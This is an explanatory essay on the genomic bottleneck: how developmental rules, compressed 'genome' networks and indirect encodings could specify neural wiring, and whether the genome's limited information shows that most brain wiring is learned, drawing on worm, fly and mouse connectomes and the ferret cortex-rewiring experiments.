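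Timing also helps organize circuits, and it takes little genetic information to specify. Varier and Kaiser (2011), in *Neural Development Features*, found that most worm neurons joined by long-distance connections form early and at around the same time, so they may have made contact while the embryo was still small. Pathak, Chatterjee and Sinha (2020), in *Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system governs its structural organization*, found that worm neurons connect preferentially to their left-right partners and to neurons of similar age, length and ancestry.

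Finally, development can remove synapses and neurons after building them. Mammals eliminate many of their early synapses, although Witvliet and colleagues saw no systematic pruning in worms. Flies remove whole neurons. In one fly lineage, males have 349 neurons and females have 205. Excluding neurons found in only one sex, the counts are 199 and 201. According to the 2025 preprint on the male connectome, cell death in females is a key cause of such differences.

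Two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, control much of this process. Male and female cells splice the RNA from these genes differently, which changes the proteins they make. Those proteins switch other genes on or off, altering which neurons survive and where they send branches. One visual cell type grows an extra branch in males that reaches neurons it can't reach in females. Small genetic differences can therefore redirect particular courtship circuits if the rest of the developmental machinery is already there.

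### Recovering the rules from data

If wiring follows rules, it should be possible to work backwards from a connectome to the rules. Kovács, Barabási and Barabási (2020), in *Uncovering the genetic blueprint of the C. elegans nervous system*, tried this for gap junctions, channels that link neurons electrically. Worms build them from proteins called innexins, and different neurons make different innexins. The model predicts the connection between neurons i and j as

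B(i, j) = Σ X(i, a) × O(a, b) × X(j, b), summed over all pairs of genes a and b.

X(i, a) indicates whether neuron i uses gene a. The rule O(a, b) gives how strongly a cell with gene a tends to connect to a cell with gene b. The researchers knew B and X, allowed only neurons that touch to connect, and solved for O. They inferred 19 interactions between innexins, five of which already had experimental support. The other 14 are testable predictions. Gap junctions are an easier case than chemical synapses, which depend on many more kinds of molecule.

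Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas (2022), in *Constructive connectomics*, asked how an axon could find a distant target in a much larger brain. When a cell divides, its daughter cells stay near each other and have similar patterns of gene activity, so a growing brain divides into regions within regions. Each region carries a chemical trace of the cells it came from. An axon could follow these traces up to a shared region and then down towards its target. The researchers found these nested regions in data on mouse brains from embryo to adult, and simulated axons used them to reach specific places. The study did not show that real axons navigate this way.

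### Leaving some of the wiring to chance

Rules for connecting cell types don't specify which individual neurons connect. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), a paper from Zador's laboratory, Lachi, Huang and colleagues argue that choosing these connections at random may be a good approach. Their model genome stores two numbers for each pair of cell types, the average strength of the connections between them and how much that strength varies. Each simulated individual draws its connections at random from these distributions. For example, with 1,000 neurons in 20 types, the genome needs 800 numbers to cover a million possible connections.

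Lachi and colleagues compared this random model with an exact one from the same laboratory, in which each genome produces only one network. Both had to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs with no training after "birth". The exact model did better under light compression, and the random one under heavy compression. They suggest that chance may therefore be especially useful in large brains.

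The model also controlled a simulated four-legged body. 100 networks were drawn at random from one genome, and each was tested on the normal body and on one with longer legs. The networks differed widely in how well they handled each body, so some individuals would probably cope if conditions changed. On average, they also performed better than a single network built from the average connection strengths.

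This result compares two compression methods and is only indirect evidence about evolution. The exact model is a special case of the random one, with the variation set to zero. Lachi and colleagues attribute the exact model's lead under light compression to their training method, which never lets the random model's variation reach zero. Real wiring could also be random because precise wiring requires more resources. Still, the random model fits the fly data fairly well. Strong connections between cell types recur, while weak ones often don't, and the mushroom body neurons that respond to smells receive largely random input.

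### Behaviour before practice

Stereotyped wiring does not by itself prove that behaviour is unlearned, because the animals could all have learned the same thing. To rule that out, researchers have to remove the opportunity to learn.

One way to test whether animals learn a behavior from their parents is to have another species raise them. Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an escape tunnel, while the closely related deer mice dig short burrows without one. Metz and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, had each species raise the other's pups. The pups still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. Oldfield mice began at 17 days old, ten days earlier than deer mice, and their first burrows already had the adult design.

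In an earlier study, *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) crossed the two species. They traced much of the difference in tunnel length to three regions of the genome and the escape tunnel to a fourth. These regions modify a digging behaviour that both species already have, rather than containing a plan of a burrow.

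Fostering removes the parents' example but not the pups' own experience of moving and digging. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) restricted experience further in zebrafish larvae, which swim along with a pattern moving beneath them. Larvae raised in the dark did this normally. The researchers raised others in a drug that blocks the electrical spikes neurons use to signal. After they washed the drug out, the fish swam in the correct direction 75 to 90 percent of the time, and recordings showed neurons already responding selectively to motion.

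The drug does not stop all communication between cells, and following a moving pattern is a fairly simple reflex. But learning from visual experience or from patterns of spikes can't explain how this circuit formed.

### What carries over to large brains

Mammals also use gradients, surface molecules and lineages to build circuits, and the burrowing mice show that a mammal can inherit a complex behaviour. But how precisely a cell type identifies a neuron changes with size. The counts below come from Schlegel and colleagues.

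| Animal | Neurons | Cell types | Neurons per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 118 | about 3 |
| Fly | 139,255 | 8,453 | about 16 |
| Mouse | about 100 million | up to 5,000 molecular clusters | at least 20,000 |

The mouse clusters are not final cell types and may be divided further, but the difference from the worm is too large for finer divisions to remove. In a worm, a rule linking two cell types nearly specifies which individual neurons connect, whereas in a mouse it leaves each neuron with thousands of possible partners. Position narrows the choice, and chance or neural activity must determine the rest.

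Grouping neurons by type also makes the inherited description much shorter. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the genomic bottleneck might work by approximately specifying the strong connections between types and largely ignoring the weak ones. Their comparison covered 572,980 connections between matched fly cell types, of which about 92,000 had more than ten synapses. A list of these stronger connections, using 12 bits to name each target type, would take about 1.1 million bits, or 0.3 percent of the fly's genome. The list would cover only part of the brain and leave out how the cells form and find their places. Nobody can yet make the same calculation for a mammal, because seeing which connections recur requires at least two complete connectomes.

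## Can a small genome generate a large network that works at birth?

Artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains because researchers can read every connection. They consist of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Before training, the weights are normally random and the network can't do the task. Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether a much smaller set of numbers could generate weights that work from the start, as a genome must generate the wiring for an animal's innate behaviour.

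### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

The algorithm uses two networks. The p-network, named for the phenotype (the organism that a genome produces), does the task. The g-network, which represents the genome, is far smaller and generates the p-network's weights.

Each neuron in the p-network has a label made of binary digits. In the biological analogy, each digit represents whether the neuron makes a certain kind of molecule. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair of connected neurons produces the whole p-network.

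In the simplest experiment, the p-network recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel has a ten-bit label, with five bits for its column and five for its row. The labels use Gray code, a binary code in which consecutive numbers differ by one bit. Nearby pixels therefore have similar labels, which helps the g-network learn rules that depend on position.

The two networks develop together:

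1. Give the p-network random weights and train it briefly on its task.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels. It is too small to memorise them all, so it can only approximate them.
3. Use the g-network to generate a complete new set of weights for the p-network.
4. Train the p-network briefly from these new weights, then go back to step 2.

The p-network's performance "at birth" is its score immediately after step 3. Shuvaev and colleagues repeated the cycle 500 times. For deeper networks, they had to phase the g-network in gradually, because an untrained g-network produced p-networks that could not learn.

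They describe the goal as finding the genome G that minimises

J(G) = E₀(G) + γ × H(G).

E₀ is the p-network's error at birth, H is the size of the genome in bits, and γ sets how much size matters relative to accuracy. In practice they picked a size for the g-network and then minimised the error, measuring size by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) instead of bits.

The digit-reading p-network has 636,010 parameters. One version of its genome has two g-networks of 951 parameters each, one for each layer of weights. A third small network and ten uncompressed numbers bring the genome's total to 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression.

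### Why the smallest g-network grows only as log N

Giving each of N neurons a unique label takes log₂ N binary digits, or 20 for a million neurons and 37 for a human brain. The g-network takes two labels at a time as input, so its number of inputs, and therefore its minimum size, grows only as log N.

Shuvaev and colleagues point out that methods that store a few numbers for each neuron need space at least proportional to N, the number of neurons. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) describes another encoding whose size grows only logarithmically with N. Each symbol in that encoding expands into four symbols of the level below, so adding one level of rules quadruples the table of connections, which is enough for twice as many neurons.

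The logarithm applies only to the smallest g-network that can tell the neurons apart, which may not be large enough to generate a useful p-network. A genome of k bits can specify at most 2ᵏ different networks, however many neurons they have, so it can specify only a tiny fraction of large networks. Compression works only if some of the networks the genome can specify do the task well.

The calculation also leaves out the information needed to label the neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues do not expect a genome to store the labels, but something has to give each neuron the right one. In an animal, cell lineages and chemical gradients do this, and the genome has to encode the mechanisms that produce them.

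### Performance before training

Shuvaev and colleagues tested image recognition on two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes). Each has ten categories, so guessing gets 10 percent right.

| Task | Parameters in the genome | Compression | Correct at birth | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
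| MNIST | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,378 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The researchers shuffled the generated weights for MNIST to test whether the g-network had learned how the weights were arranged or only their typical sizes. Accuracy at birth fell to chance. The shuffled network still learned much faster than a randomly initialised one, so weights of suitable sizes help learning even when they are in the wrong places.

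On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks' better initial performance did not make later learning faster. They began further along an ordinary network's learning curve and then followed the same curve. This surprised Shuvaev and colleagues. It means that a network can have greater innate ability without learning more easily, although they expect evolution to favour both traits.

They also tested networks that learn from rewards. For the video game BeamRider, the p-network had 3.3 million parameters. Its initial play stayed close to the trained level up to about 3,500-fold compression, which leaves fewer than a thousand parameters. Space Invaders gave similar results. BeamRider is a less demanding test than the image tasks, though, because full training only doubled the score of a random network.

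The last task was HalfCheetah, in which a network controls a simulated running animal. The p-network for this task had only 6,092 parameters, and at 4.9-fold compression it performed almost as well at birth as a trained network. The compressed networks ran conventionally, while ordinary training often produced odd solutions that earned high rewards, such as tumbling forward or sliding along upside down.

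The researchers then raised the simulated gravity by 50 percent. Both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones improved within several hundred attempts, while the uncompressed ones took much longer. Shuvaev and colleagues attribute the delay to the odd gaits, which did not work under stronger gravity and had to be unlearned. Compression might therefore have helped by excluding fragile solutions. The researchers compared the compressed networks only with uncompressed ones, so the experiment does not show whether other ways of simplifying a network would have had the same effect.

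### How far this is from a brain

In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Koulakov says that technology "cannot yet match" the roughly 400,000-fold compression needed to fit the cortex's wiring into the genome. Even the BeamRider result falls short of that compression by a factor of more than 100.

The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because Koulakov's figure covers all the wiring of the cortex and a genome has to generate only the innate part. Larger networks may also compress further, since the smallest g-network grows logarithmically with network size. On the other hand, each of these p-networks does only one task, while a brain does many.

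The compression ratios also leave out some of the design. The researchers chose the number of layers and kept the architecture fixed. For CIFAR-10 they used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. This architecture suits images before any training, and the size of the g-network doesn't include any of these design choices.

The method for finding the genome differs from evolution in two ways. First, step 2 writes what the p-network has learned back into the g-network. This is Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of acquired abilities, which DNA does not allow. Second, both networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, while evolution works without such a calculation.

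Shuvaev and colleagues concede both points but argue that the overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution. They appeal to the Baldwin effect, in which animals that learn a useful behaviour quickly leave more offspring, and selection can gradually make the behaviour innate, as though learning had entered the genome directly. In their simple model, survival depends on performance, and individuals with good innate performance take several dozen generations to displace those that have to learn everything. The model leaves out any advantage of a long childhood, and they note that it can't explain why newborn mammals are helpless for so long.

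These objections concern how the small genome was found, so they do not affect the finding that, for these tasks, a small genome can generate a large network that works at birth. Whether mutation and selection could find such a genome for a brain is a separate question.

### Other ways to generate a network

An indirect encoding is a description that generates connections instead of listing them. HyperNEAT, a method from 2009, is a close predecessor of the g-network. It places neurons at points in space and evolves a small network that takes the coordinates of two neurons and outputs their connection strength. The g-network also outputs the connection strength between two neurons, but it takes their labels instead of their coordinates.

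In 2016, David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le introduced hypernetworks, in which one network generates the weights of another and gradient descent trains the generator. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), early hypernetworks mostly generated all the weights of compact networks. *HyperZip* (2026) explains that this is hard to extend to large language models because the generator would have to output between a billion and a hundred billion numbers, which takes too much computation and tends to be unstable. Researchers therefore use hypernetworks to generate small adjustments to an existing model. The difficulty of generating so many weights is a practical obstacle to Shuvaev's suggestion that the g-network could unfold a language model layer by layer on a phone.

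Some recent work uses evolution instead of gradient descent. *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (2025) applies a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects candidates, to networks for car racing and Atari games and to a small language model. The g-network does not address how an animal can behave sensibly throughout its growth, while its nervous system keeps changing. Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) used an evolved encoding to address this problem in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*.

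Researchers added age to the inputs of HyperNEAT's small network, so that one genome could generate different wiring at each stage of development. The simulated animals had to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light. Genomes evolved only for the youngest or the oldest stage generally failed at other ages, but those evolved for three ages at once often also worked at the ages in between. They specified when and where each neuron appeared, so the evolved genome had to supply only the connections.

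#### Encodings based on genes

In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) replaced the g-network with a rule in which the genes active in two neurons determine the connection between them. Kovács and colleagues had used a similar rule for the worm's gap junctions. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the gene activities and interactions until the resulting network did its task.

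Their first version stored the gene activities of every neuron and saved little space. It needed 90 percent as many parameters as an ordinary single-layer network to match that network's 93 percent accuracy on MNIST. In the second version, each gene's activity peaks at one point in a layer and fades with distance, like a chemical gradient in an embryo. Three numbers describe each gene in each layer, however many neurons the layer has. With about 160 numbers in place of some 620,000, this version scored above 80 percent at birth. This is a 4,000-fold compression, about four times what the g-network achieved at similar accuracy.

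Gradients thus provide a compact way to produce the labels that the g-network is given. But an encoding not based on biology did about as well on the same two-layer network. It built the weights from fixed random patterns and learned only how to combine them. Much of the compression on MNIST may therefore be possible because recognising digits takes few parameters. If so, these compression ratios are a poor guide to how far a brain's wiring could be compressed.

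#### Networks that grow

Other encodings simulate growth. Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, used a small network to guide the growth of a larger one. Each part receives only local information, so no central process has to look up every pair of neurons. However, the networks grown by such methods can be very small. In one example from *MorphoNAS* (2025), a genome that sets the behaviour of three simulated chemicals grows a network of 31 neurons and 87 connections.

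Zhou (2026), in *Structure as Computation*, simulated the growth of brain tissue from one stem cell, using rules derived from gene activity in mice. The resulting network had 85 mature neurons. It classified MNIST digits no better than chance at birth, but typically reached 89 to 94 percent accuracy after one pass through the training data. Zhou concludes that the developmental rules prepared the circuit to learn quickly. Shuvaev's experiments showed the opposite pattern, with networks that performed well at birth but learned no faster. MNIST is too easy to show whether Zhou's rules helped, since the ordinary single-layer network that Barabási and colleagues trained reached 93 percent with no inherited structure.

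#### Generating the links between modules

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies a g-network to a network with memory. The network with memory reads a stream of ones and zeros. In one task, it has to report whether the last n digits contain an odd number of ones, for every n from 2 to a maximum N. Whenever it succeeds, the researchers add a copy of the same module of neurons and raise N by one. Because the modules are identical, the g-network has to generate only the links between them.

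Training the links directly means learning about 243,000 link weights when each module has 80 neurons and N is 40. The g-network handled equally hard tasks with far fewer parameters, and its size barely changed as N rose. Its size grew with the size of the modules, partly because it learned and stored a label for each neuron. Some g-networks took a long time to begin learning, depending on their random starting weights.

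Hamidi and colleagues trained the connections to the output along with the g-network, so they did not test performance at birth. Their experiment shows that a compact rule can generate connections that are useful once the rest of the network has learned to use them. Mammals may inherit something closer to these connections than to a network that can do its whole task from the start.

### Does compression improve generalisation?

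A regulariser discourages a learner from fitting accidents in its training data, to help it do better on new cases. Shuvaev and colleagues propose that the genomic bottleneck acts as a regulariser. A small genome has no room for incidental detail, so it should keep whatever is most widely useful. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* makes the same claim. If the claim is right, the genome's limited capacity is an advantage, as Zador suggested. The experiments support the claim only under some conditions.

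Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether training on one task helped with another. A g-network trained on MNIST did not help with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The p-network it generated learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suspect that both tasks are too simple to require general knowledge about images.

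Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers went better. Starting with all the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10 cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Weights from a g-network worked equally well, with 92 times fewer parameters to transfer. Compression improved transfer when only the earliest layers were transferred. With the first layer from a g-network, the new network reached 50 percent accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 with the uncompressed layer. Transferring only the last two layers from a g-network made learning slower than starting from scratch. Compression therefore seems to help with features that the two tasks share, which are mostly in the early layers.

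Barabási and colleagues tested whether their networks could tell apart five unfamiliar handwritten characters after seeing one example of each.

| Encoding | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (weights trained directly) | 89.5% |
| 10-fold compression | 90.5% |
| 25-fold | 89.3% |
| 500-fold | 86.1% |
| 1,000-fold | 83.2% |

Mild compression raised accuracy by one percentage point, and heavy compression lowered it by several. Unlike the compressed networks, the uncompressed network got worse after its peak because it began to overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Stopping its training at the peak would avoid most of that decline, so compression's advantage in accuracy is small.

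Hamidi and colleagues use "regularizing" in a different sense, to mean that the generated links are simpler and more robust. They found that two to four basic patterns were enough to reconstruct most of the variation in the g-network's links across modules, while directly trained links needed 21 to 26. The generated links were also more robust to random changes when modules had fewer than 60 neurons. Both properties are useful, but neither result measures performance on a new kind of task.

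In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) made many connections share a few evolved learning rules, expecting simulated robots and cars to adapt better. The networks hardly learned at all, so the experiment couldn't test the claim. Apparently it was too hard to find the rules and assign them to connections at the same time. Pedersen and Risi got better generalisation by starting with a rule for every connection and repeatedly merging similar ones. This order, with compression last, may matter for evolution too, since a compact design can exist and still be hard to reach directly.

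More general evidence comes from work on minimum description length, a principle that favours the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data using that model. Like the objective J, this sum has an error term and a size term. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with networks that already solved simple language tasks perfectly and let a genetic algorithm alter them. One task was to predict strings of correctly nested brackets of two kinds. When the algorithm penalised description length, the final network's error on test strings was 2 percent above the theoretical minimum. With either of two standard penalties on large weights, or with no penalty, it was 12 to 21 percent above.

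Abudy and colleagues also show that counting parameters can mislead, because one weight with enough decimal places could in principle encode an entire body of text. They therefore wrote each weight as a fraction and counted the bits, so that 1/10 takes fewer bits than 1,117/50,000. Their experiments support the idea that short descriptions generalise, but on a tiny scale. When the search could change the networks' structure, the description-length penalty selected networks that took between 113 and 431 bits to describe.

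In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared larger networks, 540 trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories. They divided the training data into 40 blocks and measured how many bits it took to encode the labels in each block, using a network trained only on the earlier blocks. From the total they subtracted the bits needed by the final network, which had seen all the data. Under certain assumptions, the difference is at least as large as the description length of what the network has learned. This difference had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

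Some of that correlation is expected, because each block was new to the network that encoded it and the measure therefore already includes errors on unseen data. Yang and colleagues compared networks whose description lengths differed for many reasons, such as depth and training settings. The claim about the genome requires that compressing a network makes it generalise better, which they did not test.

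## Does the shortage of genetic information show that most of the brain is learned?

Zador takes the genome's inability to specify every connection in the brain as a sign that evolution has compressed much innate behaviour into wiring rules. Others start from the same numbers and conclude that nearly everything in an adult mind must be learned. The numbers can't establish both conclusions, and each depends on further claims about the brain.

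### Three readings of the same numbers

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from evolution, not from some powerful learning method that nobody has discovered yet, because young animals have so little time to learn. One AI system for answering questions about pictures needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many. Squirrels can jump from tree to tree within months of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt.

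He also explains why selection would favour this. Suppose two species reach the same adult ability, but one has 98 percent of it at birth while the other has 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. Learning is worth the delay when it eventually leads to better performance. For instance, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

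Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) takes the opposite view. It proposes that all significant mental algorithms are learned, and that the genome supplies only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. Cannell was arguing against the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe the mind as a collection of specialised programs, each evolved for a problem such as recognising faces or choosing a mate.

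Cannell later quantified the argument, writing that the cortex and cerebellum can store about 10¹⁵ bits, while the genome holds about 10⁹. He called it "simply a physical fact" that most cognitive complexity is learned. His company, Vast, restated his thesis in *A Decade Later* (2025), citing the progress that AI models trained on data had made since 2015.

Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* introduces as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a large structure beneath the cortex) learn from scratch. Their output is useless at first and becomes useful only through learning. They make up about 90 percent of the brain's volume. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly built in, work from birth, and supply the goals and rewards that direct the learning.

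Learning from scratch, as Byrnes defines it, doesn't require a blank slate, because the genome could provide elaborate learning algorithms that differ between parts of the brain. The learning doesn't have to come from the outside world either. Byrnes imagines a bird that inherits a sense of what a good song sounds like but no instructions for singing it. The bird finds the right movements by trial and error and ends up with the song typical of its species.

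One of Byrnes's reasons would hold even if the genome had unlimited space. In several parts of the brain, very small neurons called granule cells seem to mix incoming signals at random. If the mixture differs from one individual to the next, evolution can't wire the next layer of neurons in advance to interpret it, so that layer has to learn. A critic accepted this argument for the cerebellum but doubted that the cortex mixes signals at random.

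### What the count rules out

Two example networks each have a million neurons and four connections per neuron. The first is Zador's grid of 1,000 by 1,000 neurons, where each neuron connects to its nearest neighbours and the grid's edges wrap around so that every neuron has four. In the second, each neuron connects to four others picked at random.

Naming one neuron out of a million takes about 20 bits, so a plain list of the connections takes 80 million bits for either network. But the whole grid can be described in a sentence of about a hundred characters, or about 800 bits at eight bits per character. Describing a grid of a billion neurons takes only a few more characters.

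Lederberg's correction for order shortens the description of the random network slightly, removing log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits per neuron and leaving about 75 million bits in total. Fewer than one random network in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than this, because there are far fewer short descriptions than there are networks.

| | Grid | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 4 million | 4 million |
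| Plain list | 80 million bits | 80 million bits |
| Shortest description | under 1,000 bits | about 75 million bits |
| Fits in a genome of a million bits? | yes | no |

The two networks have the same number of neurons and connections, and the same storage capacity. Cannell's 10¹⁵ bits is also a capacity. It is the description length of an adult brain only if the brain's wiring is as patternless as the random network's.

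The full inference can be written as an inequality. Let K(W) be the description length of the adult wiring. Let G be the information in the genome, E the information that experience adds, R the information that chance adds during development, and c a fixed allowance for the machinery that turns a genome into a brain. Then

K(W) ≤ G + E + R + c, and so E + R ≥ K(W) − G − c.

The conclusion that most of the wiring is learned depends on two premises. The adult wiring must be incompressible enough for K(W) to be far larger than G, and most of the excess must come from experience rather than chance. The random network shows why the second premise matters. A genome could produce such a network with the short rule "connect to any four neurons". Nearly all of the network's 75 million bits would then come from outside the genome, but none of them would be learned.

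Nobody can settle the first premise by inspecting a connectome, even a complete one. Finding a short rule that generates the wiring would prove that the wiring is compressible, but such a rule could exist without anyone finding it, because a short program can generate a network that looks random by every ordinary test.

Intricate wiring can also have a short description if it repeats. Suppose a module has 10,000 neurons, each connected to 1,000 others inside the module in no particular pattern. Listing these connections takes about 47 million bits, or 6 megabytes, which is within the range of estimates for the brain's share of the genome. A million copies of the module would wire up 10¹⁰ neurons, about as many as the cortex has. Nobody has found exact copying of this kind in a real cortex, but the example shows that the number of synapses is a poor guide to how much information is needed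 to specify them.

Cannell makes almost the same point himself. The human primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, but he sees no reason to think that its inherited code is more complex than that of any other module, because large modules come from "simple procedural tiling patterns". If so, the size of the cortex is not evidence that its wiring is learned. A psychologist who debated the question with him compared the brain to other organs. People accept that the genome doesn't specify the position of every cell in a heart or a liver without concluding that these organs learn their structure.

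Some of an adult's wiring can't be compressed into the genome. Identical twins can grow up speaking different languages and knowing different people, and the rules they both inherit can't account for those differences. But the shortage of genetic information doesn't show how much of the wiring is like this.

### How uniform is the cortex?

If the cortex repeats one circuit many times, its inherited description could be short. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that the cortex has much the same structure throughout. Others have since proposed a "canonical microcircuit", a basic circuit that recurs across the cortex with minor variations. Zador notes that visual and auditory cortex are wired quite similarly, although each has its peculiarities.

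Cortical areas do vary in structure. Most have between three and six layers of cells, and the primate visual cortex can have more. Layer thickness and neuron shape also vary, and the long connections between areas are clearly not random. Jeff Hawkins, whose book *On Intelligence* (2004) popularised the idea of a single cortical algorithm, accepts that areas vary but thinks they have far more in common than not.

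Similar circuits in different parts of the brain handle vision, speech, movement and planning. This uniformity weakens the argument from the shortage of genetic information, since repeated circuits take little information to specify. But it also gives Byrnes and Cannell a better argument that doesn't depend on the shortage. If the circuits start out alike, the differences in what they do must come largely from the signals they receive and what they learn from them. Byrnes adds that the cortex changes gradually from three layers to six, as one would expect if a single algorithm ran everywhere with different settings. Two unrelated algorithms would have no series of useful intermediates between them.

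The argument is weakest where it infers similar function from similar anatomy. Small differences in wiring could have large effects, and much of the brain's design could lie in the long connections between areas. The genome has room to specify these connections. If the cortex has 100 areas, a table of the connection strengths from each area to every other, at eight bits per entry, takes only about 10 kilobytes.

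Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued that intelligence comes from the diversity of the brain's hundreds of regions, each with its own architecture, and not from any single principle. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, replies that varied structures can have a common cause. Comets, planets and stars move very differently, yet one law of gravity explains all their motions. This analogy shows only that the brain could have a common principle.

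### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

If cortical areas differ mainly in the signals they receive, auditory cortex should develop like visual cortex when it receives signals from the eyes. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this in ferrets.

*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes the operation, which took place one day after birth. The surgeons cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to auditory cortex. They also removed the superior colliculus, one of the places where fibres from the eye normally end. They did not operate on the cortex or its connections from the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed visual signals to auditory cortex.

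Once the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them stripes at various angles and recorded which patches of cortex became active. In normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to stripes at one angle. Neighbouring neurons mostly respond best to similar angles, forming an orderly map. The regions for all the angles meet at points called pinwheel centres. The researchers also injected a tracer to see which cells within the cortex connect to each other.

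| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity for angle | sharp | equally sharp | no visual response |
| Pinwheel centres per mm² | 4.5 | 1.1 | none |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Size of patches | smallest | intermediate | largest |

Auditory cortex that received visual signals developed neurons as selective for angle as those in visual cortex, along with a rougher version of the map. The signals also changed the connections within the cortex, which the surgeons had not touched. This is strong evidence that the genome doesn't need to specify angle-selective neurons separately for visual cortex.

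Sharma and colleagues think the remaining differences indicate limits on how far activity can reshape the cortex, and such limits could be inherited. However, most of the fibres that reached the rewired cortex came from a different class of retinal cell from those that supply normal visual cortex, so the poorer map may be due to the different input.

#### What the ferrets could see

A companion experiment tested the ferrets' behaviour. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain, leaving the other side normal for comparison. They trained each ferret to go left when the normal side received a light and right when it heard a sound, then presented a light to the rewired side. The ferret went left, so it treated the signal as a light even though auditory cortex was processing it (Mind Hacks, *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, 2006).

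To check that the rewired cortex was responsible, the researchers destroyed parts of the pathway. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, report that destroying the normal visual thalamus made no significant difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex then largely eliminated the response to light but not the response to sound. The ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal. These tests did not show whether the ferrets could tell one angle from another, which the new map should have helped them do.

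Cannell takes the ferrets as evidence that auditory cortex can become visual cortex, and suggests that crude surgery may explain its poorer performance. Makin and Krakauer disagree, arguing that auditory cortex could process the new input with the computation it already performs, without acquiring a new function. Auditory and visual cortex both receive signals from the thalamus in a middle layer, amplify them through mutual excitation and sharpen them through inhibition. Prefrontal cortex is built differently, and nobody knows whether the same surgery would have worked there.

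Their explanation does not require a specialised visual program. It allows for a computation that works on any sensory input, which is close to what the canonical microcircuit is supposed to provide. They reject the stronger claim that any part of the cortex can learn to do anything, even in infancy. The ferret results support a shared design for the sensory areas, which would shorten the inherited description, but they don't show that all parts of the cortex are interchangeable.

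#### Evidence from people

Some children who lose the language areas of the left hemisphere in a stroke around birth still learn to speak normally, and brain scans show that they use the matching areas on the right. If any healthy cortex could learn language, language might have moved anywhere. Makin and Krakauer point out that these right-hemisphere areas already take part in language in most people, so they are extending an existing role. But the finding fits both accounts, because a supporter of the learning view could answer that these areas also have the connections most similar to those of the lost areas, which would make them the best place for a general learner to acquire language.

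Cannell also cites blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening for echoes, while scans show activity in their "visual" cortex. Makin and Krakauer reply that activity alone doesn't demonstrate a new function. Most such effects occur in higher visual areas, and some of these areas may respond to touch or sound in sighted people too.

### How cortical areas get their identity

The primary visual cortex is in the same place in everyone. Cannell concedes that this seems to strongly favour inherited modules, but he replies that a general learner would produce the same pattern if the same signals always arrived in the same places.

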